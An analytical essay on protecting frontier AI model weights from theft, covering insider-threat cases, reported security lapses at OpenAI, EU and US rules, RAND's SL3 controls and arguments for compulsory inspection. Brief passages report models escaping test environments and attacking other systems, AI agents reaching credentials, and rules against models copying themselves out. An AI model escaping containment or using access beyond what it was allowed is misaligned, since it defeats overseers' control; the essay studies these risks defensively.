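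An honest employee who passes a background check can still be forced to help thieves. In Northern Ireland in 2004, thieves took the families of two bank managers hostage and made the managers open a vault that needed both of them. The thieves got away with £26 million. A two-person rule for access to model weights would be vulnerable to the same attack, so custodians need a way to signal that they are acting under threat.

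Managers also should not assume that insiders act alone. In 1998 a group at a Russian nuclear weapons facility tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb. About a tenth of the crimes in one database involved more than one insider, yet none of the nuclear security experts in one survey thought such conspiracies were highly credible.

Warning signs are easy to ignore when acting on them is a nuisance. Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, openly defended suicide bombings for years before he killed thirteen people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009. His written evaluations were all positive. Removing him would have taken a lot of work, and he was about to move to another base. A laboratory manager does the same thing on a smaller scale by giving a troublesome engineer a good reference so that another team will take him.

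Bunn and Sagan also cite a study of computer sabotage by insiders in which 97 per cent of the culprits had already caused concern among supervisors or colleagues. The figure is of limited use because the study doesn't show how many harmless employees also cause concern.

Organisations can also trust a device or a rule too much. Researchers who tested 120 types of tamper-evident seal defeated every one in ways that the usual inspections would miss, taking about five minutes on average and using materials from a hardware shop. An intact seal on a case of drives is therefore weak evidence that nobody has opened it. Insiders can also study the safeguards. Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Moscow, searched the bureau's database for his name to see whether anyone was investigating him.

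Whether staff use security equipment properly depends on the organisation's culture. At a Russian nuclear institute, two radiation detectors stood in the corridor to the vault. Work next door set off the more sensitive one on Thursdays, so staff switched it off on those days, and everyone who worked there knew that Thursday was the best day for a theft.

The tests at Y-12 are Bunn and Sagan's main example of rules that people don't follow. Bunn and Sagan suggest removing pointless rules, because staff who learn to ignore them will ignore good ones too. One security specialist they quote estimates that at least 30 per cent of security rules in large organisations are pointless or harmful. That is an opinion rather than a measurement, but most people who have worked in a large company will find it plausible.

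Some insiders mean no harm, or much less than they cause. John Deutch handled highly sensitive secrets on an insecure computer connected to the internet while he was director of the CIA. A researcher who copies model weights to his laptop to work on the train is a similar case, and loyalty interviews won't identify him.

The last lesson is to prepare for failure as well as try to prevent it. In 2010 the Japanese prefecture of Niigata planned a drill for a nuclear accident caused by an earthquake. The regulator advised that this would alarm people, so the prefecture practised for heavy snow instead. The Fukushima disaster happened the next year. A laboratory should practise locking down the remaining copies of an AI system after a theft.

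Bunn and Sagan chose these cases because something went wrong, so the guide can't show how often the same habits do no damage. It is more useful as a checklist than for predicting which organisation will fail.

### Warnings at OpenAI

Two news reports from the autumn of 2026 describe similar habits at OpenAI. In September the *New York Times* published *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, by Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026). In November Reuters followed with an account of older warnings, which NDTV republished. Both rely heavily on people who would not give their names, but not entirely:

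| Claim | Evidence | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| Two employees warned executives of poor monitoring during model tests, months before the Hugging Face attack | Messages seen by the *New York Times* | It takes all such concerns seriously |
| OpenAI added no security measures in response | The unnamed employees | It continues to evolve its practices but needs to "move faster" |
| An outsider hacked OpenAI in 2023 and took details of its GPT-4 model | Unnamed people | The hacker reached only Slack channels open to the whole company |
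| Anyone with access to the main code store could see the details of many unrelated projects | Five unnamed people | Much of the most sensitive work is stored separately, and the store holds no weights |
| OpenAI didn't regularly review the security of its internal tools | Three unnamed people | It does now |
| Outside researchers broke into staff accounts and reached the main code store in July 2026 | The security firm Hacktron | It thanked the researchers and took steps to prevent a repeat |

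The evidence is strongest for the break-ins. OpenAI does not dispute that the first hacker got in, only how far he got, and it paid Hacktron $6,500 for the second break-in. That payment was less than the $10,000 that RAND assumes a lone professional hacker might spend on a single operation.

Executives reportedly put speed first. Frenkel and colleagues report that executives told the two employees that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. Some of Reuters' sources, who described complaints going back to before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, had the same impression of management. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote under his own name that with competition so tense, AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

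In any company of thousands, somebody will have warned about almost anything that later goes wrong, and journalists naturally talk to the people who turned out to be right. Neither report gives the number of warnings executives received, the number that were mistaken or the cost of acting on all of them, and an outsider would need those figures to judge whether the executives were reckless.

Still, OpenAI's case closely resembles Y-12's in some ways. Staff knew about the weaknesses and told their superiors, just as staff at Y-12 reported broken equipment in daily lists. Employees often modified the tools researchers use to test new models, and three of Reuters' sources said the changes weren't always checked for security problems. But responsibility at Y-12 was split between companies, while OpenAI employees said that two people, president Greg Brockman and security chief Dane Stuckey, made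 many of the daily decisions.

People outside the company also had trouble getting their warnings heard. When Hacktron reported its break-in, Stuckey wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths, though he later apologised. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit security research group, said his team's report of a serious flaw languished until he contacted friends at OpenAI. His group received $500. OpenAI says it acted immediately on the flaws that outside researchers raised.

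### Why each shortcut looks reasonable

A manager who skips a security review visibly saves two weeks, but nobody would notice a theft that the review prevented. Suppose that each skipped review adds a 0.5 per cent chance of a serious theft. In 199 cases out of 200 nothing happens, and the decision looks sensible. But if ten teams each skip one review every three months, they will skip 200 in five years, and the chance of at least one serious theft will be 63 per cent.

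Companies have legitimate reasons to move quickly, because one that falls behind loses revenue and staff, and perhaps its influence over how the technology develops. Reuters also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic keep a fairly open research culture because it attracts people and helps them find new ideas. The companies would lose some of these benefits if they isolated every project from the others.

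But the argument from competition applies less well to precautions against theft than to most others. A laboratory that hurries to stay ahead loses its lead if it lets a rival copy its work. The argument is stronger for a laboratory with a short lead, because its secrets will soon be out of date anyway.

### Sprints and upkeep

OpenAI has since put a lot of effort into security. One of Reuters' sources said an executive, Thibault Sottiaux, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes a "security sprint" in which more than 250 people used the company's models to find and fix weaknesses. OpenAI announced another sprint in early November, after Reuters asked it for comment. According to Hale's *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient* (2026), OpenAI was also raising its rewards for outside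 researchers who report flaws.

The company has accepted some delay, too. Amelia Glaese, a vice president, said that staff couldn't proceed with training runs until the runs met the new requirements, and that this would last "as long as it takes", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. The two employees say they got the opposite answer. Glaese's commitment will be more impressive if it holds when a rival is about to release a better model.

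A sprint can clear a backlog but does little about decay, which starts again the following week, as Y-12's repaired camera showed. Automation could help more, because software can repeat the same check every night, a task people find boring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's AI tools now check changes to code, sort almost all initial security alerts before a person sees them, and search the company's systems for routes an attacker could take, while people still make the high-impact decisions.

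The problem of shared causes arises here too. If related models write the code, review it and sort the alerts, they may all make the same mistake, and then the third check adds as little as the third guard in the table. Even Cathedral Systems, the outside firm in the next sprint, will use OpenAI's models. Hacktron, by contrast, used a model from Anthropic to get into OpenAI. OpenAI would probably learn more if some of its testers used other companies' models, or no models at all.

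### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Much less is public about how other companies treat such warnings. Cathedral claimed to have hacked Anthropic days before OpenAI announced its partnership with the firm. It said it had reached Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included business contacts and basic user account records, according to NDTV. The two descriptions differ considerably, and it is hard to say how serious the breach was without more detail from either company.

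Safeguards have also failed at Google, Meta and Anthropic. Frenkel and colleagues note that all three have disclosed that their models got out of test environments and attacked other systems. Google also lost thousands of pages to Linwei Ding. But we lack evidence about whether anyone had warned these companies' managers first. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and a critic of the company, told the *New York Times* that its rivals weren't much better, but that was his opinion. The lack of similar reports about Meta, for example, could mean that its managers listen to their security staff, or only that none of the staff has shown their emails to a reporter.

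## What standards and laws require, and who checks

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order a nuclear plant's managers to fix a camera if they put off repairing it. AI developers have no equivalent regulator. As of December 2026, the European Union comes closest to requiring particular measures against theft. California requires large developers to publish their security practices and follow them, and New York will require much the same from January 2027. The US federal government relies mostly on companies' voluntary cooperation.

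| Text | What developers must do to guard models | Who checks | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately; the Code lists measures | The European Commission's AI Office, mainly through documents | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish security practices and follow them | The state attorney general, who can sue | January 2026 |
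| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | A new office in the state's financial regulator | January 2027 |
| Federal orders of June 2026 | Nothing compulsory in the published texts | Nobody | – |

### The EU's list of measures

The EU's AI Act has special rules for the most capable general-purpose models, which it presumes to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Their developers must ensure "adequate" cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, so it must show compliance another way.

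A company that signs the Code first states which attackers it intends to stop, and these must include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. An earlier draft asked for RAND's SL3 or an equivalent, but the final text gives companies more room to set their own goal. It then lists measures, several of which concern doors and staff:

- The company keeps a register of every device and place where it stores the weights of unreleased models.
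- Only people who need to be there may enter data centres and other sensitive workplaces, and the company regularly inspects these for intruders and unauthorised devices.
- It checks the backgrounds of employees and contractors who can reach the weights, or might reasonably come to.
- It isolates models so that they can't copy themselves out.
- It tests its defences, including physical access and the integrity of its staff.

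The second measure would cover a search like the one that found the recorder in OpenAI's conference room. The list does not include searching people as they leave. A company may also replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. This is sensible in a fast-moving field, but it makes it harder for an outsider to say that the company has broken a rule.

The company carries out these inspections itself. The Code calls for outside security reviews where in-house expertise is insufficient, but the company decides whether its expertise is sufficient. The AI Office can read the company's reports, demand documents and evaluate the model, but it has no programme of routine laboratory visits. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were already on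 the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Under the Code, a company must send the AI Office a first report within five days of discovering a serious security breach involving its model, including the theft of weights or the model's own escape.

### What California and New York require

Most of SB 53's duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by people inside or outside the company. The law doesn't set a minimum standard for that protection, but the company must follow what it has published, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

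A company that promises to search every bag has to do it, but a promise of "appropriate physical safeguards" commits it to very little. The law therefore gives a cautious lawyer a reason to prefer the vaguer wording. Companies may also black out details to protect trade secrets or security. This is reasonable, since a published patrol schedule would help a burglar, but it prevents the public from judging the most important details.

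California's reporting duty is weaker on theft than the EU's. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office, but stolen weights count as one only if the theft results in death or injury. If an employee sold a model to a foreign government and no one was hurt, the company might not have to tell California.

The law protects employees who report serious dangers if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. A security chief probably qualifies, but a contract guard who notices that a camera has been broken for six months may not.

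New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the state later amended it to follow California's model closely. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, instead of the 15 days California allows. A new office within the Department of Financial Services will oversee the law, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If the office develops its own expertise, it could review developers' frameworks more critically than a busy attorney general would, but it still won't have a list of physical controls to inspect against.

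### What Washington has asked for

In October 2026 the Justice Department said that prosecuting Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI, supported a presidential national security memorandum on safeguarding American advances in superintelligence, according to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*. The most likely candidate is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June. It doesn't use the word "superintelligence", but MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the president has since told officials to say "super intelligence" instead of AI. The department may have applied the new term to the June memorandum or meant a different one.

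NSPM-11 is mostly about how the armed forces and intelligence agencies should buy and use AI, but one paragraph covers developers' security. It gives agencies 120 days, until early October, to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced American AI. The government may share intelligence about threats, stage mock attacks, help vet staff and improve the physical security of data centres. The help with vetting could be valuable because companies have no access to intelligence files, but any company can decline it.

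The memorandum requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year. The policies require that AI used for national security be reliable and secure, and that suppliers be unable to switch it off. They don't cover badges or exit searches at suppliers' offices. The White House also ordered a classified annex, which could contain stricter terms.

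An executive order from the same month rules out the most obvious legal route to compulsory checks. According to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*, it may not be read as authorising mandatory licensing, advance clearance or permits for AI models. The order instead provided for a voluntary framework to give the government access to advanced models before release. The framework was due by 1 August, according to the Congressional Research Service.

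Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, describes the result as licensing in practice. By mid-October the administration still hadn't published the framework, and it was unclear which models were covered. A company that depends on the government's goodwill may not feel free to refuse a voluntary request. But the published purpose of this access is to assess what models can do, especially in hacking, which officials can do without visiting the building where the weights are kept.

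Stricter rules may follow. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that covers internal controls and an external auditor, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding". Jay Clayton, who heads a new federal task force on AI, wants to turn such promises into action and is considering mandatory incident reports, according to MeriTalk. His recommendations are due by the start of February 2027. If reports were mandatory, the government would learn about failures sooner, but only those that the company had noticed.

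### RAND's 262 controls

The laws don't specify what a well-guarded laboratory should have. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) gives the most concrete answer for the level meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders. It proposes 262 voluntary controls against 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible, and says companies can introduce them in stages within 6 to 12 months.

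RAND adapted the controls from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that federal agencies already use. The full catalogue has more than a thousand controls and enhancements in twenty families. Its physical and personnel families give a good idea of what a laboratory working from such a list would have to do:

| Area | Examples from the NIST catalogue |
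|---|---|
| Entry | Keep a list of people allowed in, review it regularly, escort visitors and keep records of their visits |
| Exit | Control and record equipment leaving the site; check at the perimeter for information or components being taken out |
| Hiring | Rate each post by risk, screen people before giving them access and screen them again later |
| Moving or leaving | Review access when someone changes jobs; cancel it and recover property when someone leaves |
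| Contractors | Hold outside firms to the same personnel rules and make them report departures |

The exit checks are the most useful entry, because the EU's list has nothing similar. But the catalogue lets each organisation decide how often to do them. Many other controls also leave a value for the organisation to set, such as the number of hours allowed for cancelling a leaver's badge. Two companies could adopt the same control and get very different protection from it, if one checks bags every day and the other every quarter. An auditor therefore has to check which values a company chose as well as whether it adopted the control.

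A company would have to finish about five controls a week to introduce 262 in a year, or ten a week to do it in six months. That looks manageable for a large company, since some controls are written policies that take a few days. Others may need building work, and a rushed company is likely to leave those until last, so a count of completed controls would overstate its progress.

### Which level the companies have reached

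No leading company is publicly known to have had an outsider inspect its buildings and systems and certify it at SL3 on RAND's scale. Most public claims use the companies' own scales, which don't match RAND's.

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025. Meeting ASL-3 does not prove that a company meets SL3 on RAND's scale, because ASL-3 doesn't require protection against many of the insiders that SL3 is meant to stop. OpenAI uses its own "High" and "Critical" categories. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework does refer to RAND's scale, recommending roughly SL2 for models with some dangerous capabilities and higher levels for models that could automate AI research. These recommendations are targets and don't show what security the company has built.

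Lisa Thiergart's estimate from May 2025, which put most leading laboratories between SL2 and SL3, is too old to describe companies that have since spent heavily on security. Newer evidence is thin. In its July 2026 report on algorithmic insights, RAND says that measures at the lower levels match practices that most leading developers "might already be implementing", but this is a guess and doesn't name a company. A month later RAND published a plan for reaching SL3, which suggests that some developers had not yet reached that level. A company that started the plan on the day of publication would finish between February and August 2027.

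Break-ins provide some harder evidence. SL2 security is supposed to stop a lone professional hacker, so Hacktron's break-in at OpenAI in July 2026 was a poor result for the systems involved. But OpenAI says the code store that Hacktron reached held no weights, and Nevo, Karpur and colleagues designed the levels for weights, which a company could protect well even if its code store is badly protected. The credentials that OpenAI's own agents reached that month raise more concern about the security of the weights.

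A useful claim to have reached a security level would include the assessor's name, the date of the assessment, the buildings and systems it covered, and the results of covert tests at the doors, including the failures.

### Four ways to run the checks

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compare four arrangements that the United States could use. They base the arrangements on interviews and on seven existing US security regimes, including those for nuclear sites, chemical plants and health care. The ratings in the last two columns are their judgements.

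| Approach | Who has to comply | Who checks | Strongest sanction | Security | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Every developer of high-risk models | Government inspectors and testers | Suspension of operations | High | High |
| Conditions on federal purchasing | Developers that sell to the government | An outside assessor | Loss of authorisation | Medium | Medium |
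| Industry certification | Developers that join | An outside auditor and an industry committee | Public loss of the certificate | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | Nobody | None | Low | Low |

Current federal policy is closest to the last row. The partnerships in NSPM-11 offer much the same help that Mitch and colleagues describe in that row, such as shared intelligence, mock attacks and staff vetting. Mitch and colleagues expect such help to improve security only in particular areas and only at companies that take part. The memorandum's threat to end contracts slightly resembles the second row.

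If the government sets demanding purchasing conditions, a developer that earns most of its money elsewhere can stop selling to it. The conditions therefore have to be mild enough to keep the companies whose models most need protecting as suppliers. Certification has a similar problem, because the companies that would have to agree on the rules would also pay for them. An advantage of certification is that engineers who helped write a rule are more likely to understand it and less likely to work around it.

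In the strictest model, Congress would create a new institute within the Commerce Department. Developers would register their models and assess their own security, and the institute would sort them into tiers by risk. Each developer would submit a security plan for approval and inspection. It would then face audits, quarterly risk reports and government attempts to break in. Employees could report problems directly, with legal protection.

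### What nuclear and chemical plants teach

The sequence closely resembles the one the US government used for chemical plants from 2007. Owners reported what dangerous chemicals they held, and officials placed each of the riskier sites in one of four tiers. The sites wrote security plans, and inspectors visited to check them. A plant could often choose how to meet a standard, so a small warehouse didn't need the same fence as a refinery. Mitch and colleagues call this proportionality and recommend it for AI.

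The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which ran the programme, said that more than a third of its inspections had found at least one security gap, even though the sites had written their own plans and knew inspectors were coming. The inspections stopped in July 2023, when Congress let the programme's legal authority lapse. A company that had built its security around inspectors' visits could then let that security weaken.

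The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tells nuclear power plants what kind of attack they must be able to defeat, and it stages a mock attack on each plant at least once every three years. An AI regulator could do the same by defining a theft that a laboratory must be able to stop, such as one by an employee with a valid badge and a two-terabyte memory card, and then staging a mock theft of that kind.

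According to Mitch and colleagues, a regime needs capable leadership, clear requirements, and ways to verify and enforce compliance. When one of these is weak, more firms fail to comply and more gaps appear. California has a means of enforcement but no specific requirements, and no one enforces the requirements on RAND's SL3 list.

### The case for compulsory inspection

A company whose model is stolen bears only part of the damage. In an invented example, a theft would cost the company $1 billion and everybody else $9 billion, because the thief uses the model for cyberattacks. A new control costs $20 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft by one percentage point. This saves the company an average of $10 million a year, so a manager who considers only the company's accounts will reject it. Counting everybody's losses, the control saves $100 million a year, five times its cost.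 A gap like this exists whenever outsiders would share the harm.

Competition gives companies a reason to put off security repairs. If one company delays a release for two weeks to fix its doors, its rivals gain two weeks. If an inspector can make all of them fix their doors, none falls behind the others. This only works for companies under the same inspector, which would not include a laboratory in China.

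Inspection also helps outsiders judge how well a model is guarded. At present they have to rely on company statements, leaks and break-ins. An inspector could see the results of covert tests without publishing them.

### The case for leaving it to companies

Companies already have strong reasons to guard their models, which are among their most valuable assets. US trade-secret law adds another, because a company can sue over a stolen secret only if it took "reasonable measures" to protect it. A company that left its prototypes by an unlocked door might therefore lose its case.

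Inspectors may also do their job badly. NRC inspectors missed the sleeping guards at Peach Bottom, and federal staff at Y-12 couldn't check the guards' test questions themselves. People who understand the security of AI data centres are scarce, and an AI company can pay them far more than a government can. Without such experts, an agency tends to check paperwork, and the company's security staff then spend their time producing it.

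Rules can also go out of date, so Thiergart and colleagues want standards for AI data centres that can be updated and that don't slow research more than necessary. Both aims are hard to meet if the law specifies details such as wall thickness. Collecting every laboratory's security plans also makes a regulator a very attractive target, and its own staff could misuse their access to the plans.

The cost of security falls hardest on small firms. If a full programme costs $20 million a year, it takes 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a company that brings in $20 billion, and 20 per cent for one that brings in $100 million. The small firm might give up on advanced models, leaving the field to a few large companies. California avoids most of this problem by setting a revenue threshold of $500 million. But revenue measures what a company can afford, and a start-up with rich investors and no customers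 could hold a model well worth stealing. It would be better to base the duty on what the model can do and let small firms share the cost, for instance by renting space in a data centre that an inspector has already approved. A start-up that did this would have to guard only its own offices and laptops.

These are good objections to inspecting every AI company, but they are weaker against inspecting only the few that hold the most capable models. Those companies can afford inspections, and a small team of well-paid inspectors could cover them all. The team should arrive unannounced and spend most of its time trying to get things out of the building.
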